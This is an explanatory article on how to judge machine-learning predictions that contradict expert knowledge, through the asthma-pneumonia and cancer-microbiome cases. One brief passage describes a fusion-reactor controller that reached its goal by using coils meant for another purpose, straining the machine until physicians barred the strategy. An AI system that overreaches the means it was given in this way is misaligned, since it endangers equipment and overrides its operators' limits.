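# Checking model predictions that contradict expert knowledge before using them

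## Why a model and an expert may disagree

A machine-learning model is a program that finds patterns in recorded examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Hospitals use such models to estimate how ill a patient is likely to become, weather services to forecast storms, and laboratories to decide which experiments to run. Sometimes a model produces a surprising output, which is a prediction or learned pattern that domain experts (people trained in the subject, such as physicians, forecasters or biologists) would have judged false or very unlikely. These experts and the developers, who prepare the data and build or maintain the model, then have to decide what to do with it. Usually neither group can settle the matter alone, because the output may be a discovery about the subject or the result of a fault in the data, and the two are hard to tell apart at first.

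### A word that counts the wrong way

In Amazon product reviews, the word "problems" predicts a positive review. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained one classifier for each of five product categories to tell good reviews from bad ones. Each was trained on 200,000 reviews, half with five stars and half with one, and gave every word its own weight regardless of the words around it. In the good reviews, "problems" appeared in phrases such as "no more problems" and "without any problems", while the bad ones had "problems with" and "problems since". Satisfied customers often mention problems to say there are none, but the classifiers capture only the word's association with five stars. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review, because customers expect a part to fit and mostly mention it when it didn't.

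A pattern that looks absurd can still be sound. Qu and colleagues note that when a feature seems to point the wrong way, the cause may be an oddity in the training data or a real regularity that is not obvious from the pattern alone. They studied the second possibility, using only words whose removal made the classifier measurably worse. Fifty volunteers who judged such words without help were right half the time, no better than guessing. This is partly because the researchers had picked the words for being puzzling and the volunteers were ordinary shoppers. Volunteers who saw a chart of how often each word occurred in good and bad reviews judged the words correctly more often, but they were not significantly better at describing when a customer would use the word that way, so people can accept a surprising pattern without understanding it.

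### The basic terms

The star rating in this example is the label, the recorded answer that a model learns to predict and that developers score it against. Qu and colleagues used a held-out test, in which the developer sets aside cases from the same source as the training data and checks the model on those. They scored each classifier on 10,000 reviews from the same product category. External validation is more demanding because it uses data from another place, time or population. For example, the word "minutes" counted towards a good review of car products, where customers wrote "5 minutes to install", but towards a bad review of pet products, which tended to break within minutes. A classifier moved from one category to the other would therefore give "minutes" a weight with the wrong sign, even though the data in both categories was sound.

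An artefact is a result that comes from how people collected, processed or tested the data and not from the thing they were studying. A common source of artefacts is leakage, where the model has information in training or testing that it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured accuracy. If copies of one review were in both the training and test data, for instance, the classifier would get credit for memorizing it. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) surveyed the literature and found leakage errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They then examined civil war prediction, where researchers had claimed that complex models far outperformed older statistical ones. Every paper that made the claim failed to reproduce because of leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively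 better than decades-old methods. No reader, including a domain expert, could have caught these errors from the papers alone.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but isn't reliably linked to what the developers want the model to detect. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the original pictures equally well: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (moons were smaller). Testing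 on held-out pictures with the same layout therefore could not show which rule the network had learned.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that did well at the hospitals that supplied its training scans but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token that appears in the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the model could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone. The hospital is a confounder, a factor that influences both the input (how the scan looks) and the outcome (how many patients are ill) and so creates a misleading association between them.

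### Four explanations and what they predict

When a domain expert rejects a model's output, at least four explanations are possible, and they imply different results in data that nobody has examined yet.

The model may rely on an artefact, in which case its accuracy should last only as long as new cases share the fault. Geirhos and colleagues pass on a story from an animal laboratory in which rats seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, although the rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story rests on a personal communication from one researcher, so it serves only as an illustration. Specialists had reason to doubt the result because of what they knew about the retina, and their doubt led to a test that could have proved them wrong.

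The expert may also be mistaken. In that case the pattern the model found is real, so it should keep turning up when other people collect the data by other means, and it often leads to further predictions that also hold. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) includes an account by the physicist Mario Krenn, who in 2014 set a program to assemble virtual optics experiments and calculate the quantum state each would produce. He allowed it two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, which means roughly that the two photons always match in one of three possible states. Krenn took nine dimensions, three times three, to be the upper limit for the combination, but a week later the program had found an arrangement that produced ten.

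Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to see why. He had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair. In the program's arrangement, either crystal could emit all four photons, and the two possibilities existed in superposition, which added a dimension. The technique resembled one from a famous experiment of the early 1990s that Krenn had not known about. His program calculated from known physics rather than learning from records, so the other possible explanation was a bug in the simulator. Working out the mechanism by hand ruled that out. Krenn and his colleagues then extended the idea to many other cases and used it to predict effects, some of which several laboratories have since observed.

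The label may also be wrong, or may record something other than what people think it records. The model will still match the label wherever people produce it in the same way, so even external validation may miss the error. It shows only when someone measures the thing itself in another way. In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion describes work by Ludwig and Mullainathan, who trained a model on more than 50,000 arrests in one North Carolina county to predict whether a judge would detain the defendant before trial. Volunteers who compared altered photographs identified two features associated with release: looking well-groomed and being heavy-faced. The label in this case is the judge's decision, so anyone who took it as a measure of how dangerous the defendant was would draw a conclusion about faces and crime that the data cannot support, and more data from the same courts would not correct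 the mistake.

Finally, a pattern may hold in past data and still mislead someone who uses it to make a decision. Bell and Wang (2024) give an example in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness. The pattern will still hold next year, but lighting the beach would not change the tide. Tests that rely only on observation won't reveal this problem, because the correlation fails only when someone intervenes. Decisions are interventions, so a hospital choosing whom to admit could be misled by the finding that asthma goes with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

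| Explanation | New cases from the same source | Cases from elsewhere | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model relies on an artefact | Pattern holds | Pattern weakens or vanishes, unless the fault is there too | Data free of the suspected fault |
| The expert is mistaken | Pattern holds | Pattern holds wherever the same cause operates | A mechanism, and further predictions that come true |
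| The label is wrong or measures something else | Pattern holds | Pattern holds where people record the label in the same way | Measuring the outcome again by another method |
| The pattern misleads the decision | Pattern holds | Pattern holds while people go on acting as before | Evidence of what happens when people act differently |

A held-out test gives the same result in every row, so a high score does little to settle a disagreement between a model and an expert. External validation is more useful, mainly for exposing artefacts. But failing it doesn't prove that a pattern is an artefact, because a real pattern may hold only in the population it came from, as the example of the word "minutes" showed.

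The word "spurious" does not help much in these disagreements, because experts and developers both tend to use it but can mean different things by it. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applies it to correlations that tend to change when real-world data shift, while statisticians apply it to correlations that are not causal. The link between tides and night light is stable but not causal, so it is spurious only in the statisticians' sense. Bell and Wang surveyed how machine-learning researchers use the term and found four different complaints: that a correlation is irrelevant to the task, that it won't generalise, that no human would use it, or that it does harm. The third complaint applies to nearly every surprising output, so it gives little reason to doubt any particular one.

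### How much a passed test should count

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a test result can change a reasonable person's confidence in a surprising output. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 surprising outputs (5%) are real findings and 950 are artefacts. If real findings pass the held-out test 90% of the time and artefacts pass 30% of the time, then 45 real findings and 285 artefacts pass. An output that passes therefore has a 45 in 330 chance of being real, or about 14%.

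The developers now run an external test on the remaining findings. If 80% of the real findings and 5% of the artefacts pass, 36 real findings and about 14 artefacts are left, and the chance that a remaining finding is real rises to about 72%. But the new data may share the flaw of the old, as they would if a second hospital marked its scans in the same way as the first. If 60% of the artefacts pass for that reason, 171 are left alongside the 36 real findings, and the chance is only about 17%. The developers would have done the same amount of work in both cases and could truthfully write "externally validated" in both.

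The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after the test = odds before the test × (share of real findings that pass ÷ share of artefacts that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 3 for the held-out test, 16 for the good external test and about 1.3 for the flawed one. In *Phantom Evidence*, a preprint on false positives in science, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) stress that the ratio depends mostly on the denominator, because genuine results nearly always look good. Their example is software that reconstructs what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. If the test is whether the picture looks realistic, they suppose that genuine reconstructions pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, so the ratio is 1.06 and passing is almost no evidence. If the test is whether the reconstruction can be used to identify the true image among 100 candidates,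 they suppose pass rates of 90% and 1%, so the ratio is 90.

A harder test can also leak information, for example when the scoring uses the same image features as the reconstruction method. In one group's reanalysis, scoring of this kind matched reconstructions to the right image in a pair about 75% of the time, against 50% by chance, even though the reconstructions differed substantially from the original images. On an independent measure, accuracy fell to near chance.

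Multiplying the ratios assumes that the tests are separate evidence, and results that share a shortcut or a contaminated dataset are not. Reporting only the best of many attempts also weakens a test. If the developers in the invented example tried ten independent external datasets and reported one success, an artefact would get through about 40% of the time, and the chance would rise from 14% to about 28% instead of 72%. In practice, nobody knows the pass rate for artefacts in advance. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring it with negative controls, such as having the model predict something that the input cannot reveal. A sound model should fail these tests, so passing one indicates a leak or a shortcut.

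The starting figure reflects the domain expert's doubt. If it were 1% instead of 5%, passing the same two tests would raise the chance to about 33%; if it were 20%, the chance would rise to about 92%. An expert and a developer who disagree after seeing the same results may have started with different figures, so it helps to write the starting figure down before testing begins. How high the chance must be to act on it is a separate question that depends on the consequences of being wrong.

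*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), a position paper about AI systems that do research, points out that a scientific rule implicitly covers conditions nobody has measured, so no held-out data can test it there. It calls for at least one check of the mechanism before anyone accepts a novel claim. Krenn's ten-dimensional state got such a check, which did more to settle the question than rerunning the program could have.

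### The cost of rejecting every surprise

If 5% of surprising outputs are real findings, an expert who rejected every surprising output would be right 95% of the time but would miss every real finding. In the invented example, the two good tests discard 14 of the 50 real findings, while rejecting every surprise discards all 50. The expert would also find this loss hard to notice. An artefact that is wrongly accepted will eventually produce predictions that fail, but *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* observes that a missed discovery never shows up in a check of outcomes.

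Champion discusses the philosopher Ratti's argument that machine learning cannot in practice revise theory in molecular biology, because researchers use existing theory to decide whether an unexpected output is reliable. Champion thinks this is too pessimistic, partly because people can label a thing without having explained it. I think this reply is fair about labels, but Ratti's worry would come true in any field that rejected outputs just because they conflicted with theory.

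Expert knowledge can go out of date. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo played on the fifth line a kind of move that players had learned to make only on the third or fourth. David Silver of DeepMind, who was there, recalls that some players thought the move was an artefact of operator error. AlphaGo won the game, and the move is now part of ordinary Go knowledge. Such stories can't be used to estimate how often experts are wrong, because Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for being surprising.

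In one of those accounts, the experts were wrong about whether a result was possible but right to object to how the model achieved it. Researchers trained a controller by trial and error to hold the hot plasma in a fusion reactor steady with magnetic coils. The controller did this for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. However, it used coils meant for a different purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new but asked the team never to use it again because they feared it could break the reactor. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it controlled the plasma without the strain.

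## Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

### Choosing patients to treat at home

In the mid-1990s the Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Pneumonia had led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987, and home care was much cheaper and more comfortable for mildly ill patients. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the project's plan for a model that a doctor could consult when unsure about a patient. The physicians wanted the death rate among patients it marked as low-risk to be no more than about 1%.

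The main dataset held the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 features (recorded facts about a patient, such as age, temperature, other illnesses and blood tests), and the label was whether the patient died in hospital. The hospitals had admitted every patient, so the data contained no outcomes for home care. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) therefore states the assumption that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home.

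The researchers trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352. One was a neural network, which passed each patient's features through layers of weighted sums with about 600 adjustable weights in total. Another learned if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient is at high risk." When each model selected the same percentage of patients as the safest, anywhere from 10% to 60%, the death rates among those selected differed by less than one percentage point between any two models.

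Later accounts show a clearer lead for the neural network. They compare models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one of the project's datasets, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

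The larger gap seems to come from a second dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been at home throughout. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used it to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for problems such as respiratory failure. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 with fewer training patients, and the researchers suspected that its way of choosing variables had caused the lower score. The rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network. So even then, people could have used a model they could read with little or no loss of accuracy.

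### The rule that physicians questioned

Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the rule learner produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The physicians considered asthma a serious risk factor, so the developers asked them about the rule at the next project meeting.

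The physicians said that the pattern was probably real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they treated asthmatics quickly and aggressively, often in intensive care. Asthmatics also tend to watch their breathing and seek help sooner. The physicians thought that this care had brought the death rate of asthmatics below that of other patients. A model trained on the records would rate asthmatics as low-risk, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home might take away the care that had kept them alive.

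The team decided not to use the neural network on patients. They assumed that it had learned the asthma pattern from the same data, and they knew several ways to repair that, such as retraining it without asthmatics. But they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. In a hypothetical example from Caruana and colleagues, pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, so the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team went ahead with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a developer could correct it by changing one weight.

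### Risk under past care and risk under a new decision

A model can accurately predict the deaths in a hospital's records and still lead the hospital to send home patients who need intensive care, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of whom have asthma. It sends all the patients with asthma to intensive care, where 5% of them die. Without intensive care, 20% would die. The other 900 receive ordinary care, and 11% of them die. The records therefore show 5 deaths among the 100 patients with asthma and 99 among the other 900.

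A model trained on these records gives asthmatics a risk of 5% and everyone else a risk of 11%. Both figures are correct, and they would hold up on held-out data and in external validation at any hospital that treats asthmatics the same way. But if the hospital starts sending home every patient with a predicted risk below 6%, it will send home all 100 asthmatics and nobody else, and 20 of them will die instead of 5.

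The model and the hospital are dealing with different quantities:

risk under past care = chance of death for a patient with these features, given the treatment that such patients used to receive

risk under the new decision = chance of death for a patient with these features, if the hospital sends the patient home

Records of past care measure the risk of dying from pneumonia for patients with asthma who receive the usual treatment. They measure the risk of sending such patients home only if some similar patients went home and no other difference, such as how ill they looked, explains why they did. This resembles the problem of selective labels, where outcomes exist only for the cases in which a person chose to test or act. Which risk matters depends on the user. Caruana points out that an insurance company setting money aside for future claims needs the risk under usual treatment, so it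 should keep the asthma pattern in its model.

In the project's 2005 paper, the network would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, and 5 of those 394 (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 patients at home, and 5 of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the network could save about $1.5 billion a year nationally without lowering the quality of care. However, 132 of the 394 patients had received hospital care. The paper's other counts imply that 3 of the 5 dire outcomes were in this group, a rate of about 2.3% even with hospital care. The numbers are very small, and the researchers called the analysis preliminary and stated the assumption behind it. But the network would have sent these 132 patients home instead, and the 1.3% average is a poor guide to their risk.

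### A model that experts can read and edit

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom (10.86%) had died. They used the same split into training and test patients and a newer kind of model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The function g converts a probability p into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which separate contributions can be added. Every patient starts with the score β₀. Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, that shows how many points a given value adds or subtracts. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features and is drawn as a coloured map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no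 pair terms.

The software fits the single-feature curves first, then looks for pairs of features that explain some of the remaining error. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 resampled versions of the data and drew the spread as error bars. They also shifted each curve to average zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not change the average prediction.

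Each point added to a patient's score multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. For example, if the baseline score is −2.2, the risk of dying is about 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35 points, which raises the risk to roughly 14% if everything else about the patient is average. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the score to −0.85 or higher and the risk to about 30% or more.

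| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees, added in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The additive model with pairs did best, although the differences were small. Most of its lead over logistic regression may come from how it handles numerical measurements. For logistic regression, medical experts had divided these measurements into ranges, so patients aged 74 and 75 were treated as the same age. When the researchers gave the additive model the same ranges, its score fell by about 0.01.

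The model's second graph shows the score for asthma, which is below zero, so asthma lowers the predicted risk. A developer can delete the term, which treats asthma as irrelevant, or redraw it so that asthma adds to the risk. If the physicians are right, the score should be positive, but they would have to supply its size themselves because the data contain nobody who stayed at home.

Caruana advises against handling such patterns by removing the feature before training. Other features can carry part of the same information. For instance, wheezing is one of the 46 features and is common in asthma, so a model trained without the asthma field could still give some asthmatics a lower risk. Keeping the field lets the model represent the pattern in the asthma term, where people can see it, though some of it may still end up in the curves for related features.

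### Other patterns in the same data

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma, earlier and more aggressive care, and said they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. The 1990s team did not know about either pattern because the rule learner had produced no rules about them. A readable model trained alongside an opaque one therefore shows only some of what the opaque one may have learned.

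The graph for heart rate had a different explanation. It showed high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates, but 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, and no recorded rate was between 40 and 120. The 1997 paper explains that the company that compiled the database entered zero both for normal values and for values missing from the medical record. A model can still predict well from these zeros, provided that the next hospital enters its data in the same way.

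Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, had many zeros for the same reason, and patients with a zero had a lower predicted risk. The researchers took this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, the lower prediction reflected a doctor's judgement of the patient rather than a measurement of kidney function. A hospital that began testing everyone would lose that information.

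In the model's age curve, risk jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86, and the researchers could not tell why from the model alone. They suggested that retirement might change people's insurance and activity around 67, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The second jump might also be an accident of the sample, so they proposed training on other data to see whether it persists.

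### Was intensive care the reason?

The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact but gives no figures for it. In Caruana's more tentative account two years later, the physicians said that asthmatics were probably admitted at once and "possibly even" to intensive care. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper mentions the asthma rule.

Quick admission to hospital, one part of the explanation, cannot account for a difference between the 14,199 patients, because all of them were in hospital. Intensive care could, but none of the 46 features records whether a patient received it, so nobody could have checked the explanation using those features alone. The second dataset did record intensive care, which might have allowed a direct comparison.

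Asthmatics could also have a lower death rate without being treated differently. If doctors worry about asthma, they may admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia whom they would otherwise have sent home. The asthmatics in hospital would then be less ill on average than the other patients, so a smaller share of them would die.

Later hospital data also associate asthma with lower mortality but do not fit the intensive-care explanation well. In *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality* (2017), Joe Zein and Serpil Erzurum of the Cleveland Clinic analyzed American hospital records from 2012 for 23,386 patients with asthma and 203,603 without, all in hospital with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection or a skin infection. They excluded current and former smokers to avoid confusing asthma with lung disease caused by smoking.

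After adjustment for age, sex, income, race and other illnesses, the asthmatics had 59% lower odds of dying in hospital. The reduction was significant for each of the three infections. Four other datasets gave similar results, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance.

In this study, asthmatics had 20% lower odds of admission to intensive care than other patients (95% confidence interval, 36% to 1% lower), and their stays were shorter and cheaper. If intensive care were the reason, they should have been admitted to it more often, so this counts against the standard explanation. The evidence is not decisive, because the interval nearly includes no difference and hospital practice may have differed between 1987 and 2012.

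Zein and Erzurum propose a biological explanation instead. Asthma keeps some of the body's defences against infection active, which might help to clear bacteria sooner. The results fit this idea, but they would also fit a lower threshold for admission for patients with asthma, because patients who enter hospital less ill should have fewer deaths, less sepsis, shorter stays and less need for intensive care. The researchers do not list how ill patients were on arrival among their adjustments, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

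A person can be more likely to catch an infection and less likely to die once in hospital with it. Earlier studies linked asthma with a higher risk of invasive pneumococcal infection, a serious bacterial disease. Zein and Erzurum see a conflict with their own findings, but both results could be true. The same distinction applies to the physicians on the Pittsburgh project, who knew that asthma was a risk factor for catching pneumonia but were looking at a rule about dying from it.

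Sending more asthmatics home might be safe if asthma itself protects people, but it could be dangerous if asthmatics did well because of their treatment, or only seemed to do well because doctors admitted milder cases. The data come only from hospital patients, so they cannot show which explanation is correct. The physicians' warning, based on their clinical knowledge, was still a good reason not to act on the pattern, even though their explanation for it remains unproven.

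### Readable models or validated ones

The case has become a standard argument for models that people can read. Caruana and colleagues argue that experts should be able to inspect and correct a model before anyone uses it on patients. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, arguing that developers should build readable models from the start. She adds that when the data consist of meaningful features, these models are often as accurate as black boxes. The pneumonia results support her claim about accuracy.

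In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) disagrees with a general demand for explanations. Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain, and psychiatrists prescribe lithium without a settled account of how it works. He argues that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method produces good results can matter more than explaining how. In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly recommend thorough internal and external validation, because they think current explanation methods, such as the heat maps that accompany image models, are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. Much of their criticism concerns explanations added to an opaque model afterwards, so it applies less to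 an additive model, whose curves are the model itself.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as validation. The asthma pattern would pass any test that compares predictions with past records, whether from the original hospitals or from others with similar practices. Lithium was accepted because of trials in which some patients took it and others did not. The equivalent for a prediction model is a trial that gives only some doctors access to it and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Cooper and colleagues proposed such a trial in 1997 because they considered it unethical to send patients home at random. Their 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of this general kind with 1,743 patients, in which giving doctors the output of a mortality model reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. London's argument is persuasive if verification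 means a trial like this, but much less persuasive if it means a high AUC.

People who read a model to check it mostly question what surprises them. The asthma term stood out because it lowered the predicted risk, when readers would expect asthma to raise it. Cancer raises the predicted risk, as expected, so a reader has little reason to ask how much of the rise comes from the disease and how much from decisions about treatment. If doctors treated some cancer patients less aggressively, the cancer graph would have the same fault but look normal.

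Accuracy measured after a model enters use can also mislead. In the invented asthma example, the harm would be visible because 20% of the asthmatics would die when the model had predicted 5%. But *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that using a model can harm a group of patients while the model still ranks patients well, because the harm makes its predictions come true.

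Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 cancer patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. All receive treatment, and 50 of the first group and 30 of the second die within a year. A model that gives the fast-growing group the higher risk has an AUC of about 0.60. Doctors then stop treating that group because of its poor outlook, and 80 of its patients die instead of 50. The AUC rises to about 0.75. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 30 more patients had died.

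Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that checking calibration does not solve this. If a model is calibrated, then about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk of dying will die, for example. They show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after its introduction, the decisions based on it have not changed the outcomes, so it was no use for those decisions.

### When an expert edits out a true finding

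Additive models are easy to edit, which is also a danger, because a physician can delete a pattern that is correct but unfamiliar. A held-out test cannot show whether deleting the asthma term was a mistake, because the deletion should make the model slightly less accurate on past records whether or not the physicians are right about home care.

Data about treatment would be more useful evidence. Developers could compare how often asthmatics and other patients went to intensive care, and how ill each group was on arrival. They could also look at asthmatics whom doctors had treated at home, allowing for the likelihood that most were mild cases. Caruana and colleagues made any edit for chronic lung disease and chest pain depend on further investigation, but for asthma they went straight to repairing the model.

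Editing the model was still reasonable for decisions about admission. If the physicians were wrong, the edited model would keep some asthmatics in hospital unnecessarily, which would cost about $7,100 extra each by the 1994 estimates in the project's later paper and expose them to some risk from the hospital stay. If they were right, using the unedited model would lead to deaths, 15 for every 100 asthmatics sent home in the invented example. A hospital can therefore make the edit as a precaution before anyone knows why asthmatics do better.

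Editing the curve is a precaution, and it causes problems if people later mistake it for a discovery about asthma. Developers can guard against this by keeping the original curve beside the edited one, with a note of who changed it, for which decision, and what evidence would lead them to change it back. An insurer could keep using the original. Researchers could use it too, since an association found in both the 1987 and 2012 records still needs an explanation.

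## Microbes used to identify cancers

### A proposed blood test

The asthma pattern was in the hospital records, whatever caused it. A model can also rely on a pattern that was never in the samples, as happened when researchers tried to identify cancers from traces of microbes.

When a laboratory sequences a tumour, it reads the DNA as millions of short fragments, called reads. Nearly all of them are human, but any bacteria or viruses in the tumour should leave some reads too. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American database, holds reads from tumours, nearby healthy tissue and patients' blood. *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) searched the reads from 18,116 of its samples, covering 33 types of cancer, for microbial DNA. The paper reported that most types had a distinctive mixture of microbes, which also left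 traces in the blood.

The team trained classifiers on counts of reads from 1,993 genera (groups of related species). Some distinguished one type of tumour from all the others, some distinguished tumours from healthy tissue, and some identified a cancer from blood. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), who later reanalysed the data in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, report that most of the classifiers were between 95% and 100% accurate. The blood classifiers also worked for patients with early-stage cancer, so the team proposed developing them into a diagnostic test.

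*Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the samples came from about 10,000 people and that several companies began trying to develop blood tests for cancer. Retraction Watch reports that the study was key to the founding of the start-up Micronoma and that other papers cited it 610 times. More than a dozen of them reused its data to look for further links between microbes and cancer.

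High accuracy is easy to achieve when a cancer is rare. Only 79 of the samples came from patients with adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, so a model that always predicted "no" would be right more than 99% of the time. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) reports that only five of the 33 models Poore's team built after its strictest removal of contaminants were significantly more accurate than giving the same answer every time.

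### Organisms that had no reason to be there

The adrenal model was one of the better ones. It found 96% of the adrenal cancers, and 71% of the samples it flagged were adrenal cancers. Its most important feature by far was *Hepandensovirus*, a genus of viruses that infect shrimp and other crustaceans.

Many of the other models relied on equally unlikely organisms. The top feature for bladder cancer was a bacterium from seaweed, and the top feature for melanoma of the eye was a bacterium that causes disease in coral. The model for cervical cancer relied on a grapevine virus, the one for colon cancer on a cereal virus, and the one for prostate cancer on *Ignicoccus*, which biologists had found in hot vents on the sea floor.

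One model, for liver cancer, did make biological sense, because its top feature was the genus that includes the hepatitis B virus, a known cause of the disease. But it was no more accurate than always answering "no", and only 40% of the samples it flagged were liver cancer. It performed worse than the model that relied on a shrimp virus.

The classifiers could have been right despite the implausible organisms, which might have come from contamination or from software that gave a real human virus the name of a related one. Gihawi and colleagues say the organisms were not a fatal flaw in themselves but led them to examine the models more closely. They found two faults, one in how the original researchers had counted microbes and one in how they had adjusted the counts.

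### Human DNA counted as bacterial

The Cancer Genome Atlas had already compared every read with a reference copy of the human genome. Poore's team treated the reads that did not match as possibly microbial. But this comparison misses many human reads. When Gihawi and colleagues compared the leftover reads from three types of cancer with a newer, complete human genome, they found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample.

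Poore's team then used a program called Kraken to look for stretches of at least 31 DNA letters that matched one of 59,974 microbial genomes. Many of these genomes were unfinished drafts, and some drafts contain human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. A leftover human read could match the mislabelled DNA in a bacterial genome, and Kraken would count the read as that bacterium because the database did not include the human genome.

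The original study counted an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per bladder cancer sample. Gihawi and colleagues found 36 after filtering out more human DNA and using a database with complete bacterial genomes and the human genome. Among counts of 10 or more in the original bladder data, 98.5% were at least ten times too high.

They also tested the explanation on a single bladder tumour. They compared its leftover reads with a database that contained only *Streptococcus* genomes, including drafts, and got about 1.4 million matches. About 98% of the matching reads also matched the human genome. When they added the human genome to the database and changed nothing else, the number of *Streptococcus* matches fell to 10,792.

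This explains why the counts were so high, but it doesn't so easily explain how the classifiers could tell tumours apart, since every sample contained human DNA. It also cannot explain the shrimp virus, *Hepandensovirus*. Of 17,625 samples, 17,624 had no reads from this virus, and the other had two.

### How zeros became a signature

Several centres with different equipment and contaminants had sequenced the samples, so Poore's team normalised the counts, adjusting them to remove differences unrelated to cancer. A program called Voom put the counts on a logarithmic scale, and another, SNM, corrected them for technical variables such as the sequencing centre. Because zero has no logarithm, Voom gives even an absent microbe a nonzero value, which SNM can then raise or lower.

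None of the adrenal cancers contained *Hepandensovirus*, but 71 of the 79 samples ended up with exactly the same value for it, 3.078874655. Only 77 samples in the rest of the dataset had a value that low or lower, so a classifier could find 90% of the adrenal cancers with a single cut-off.

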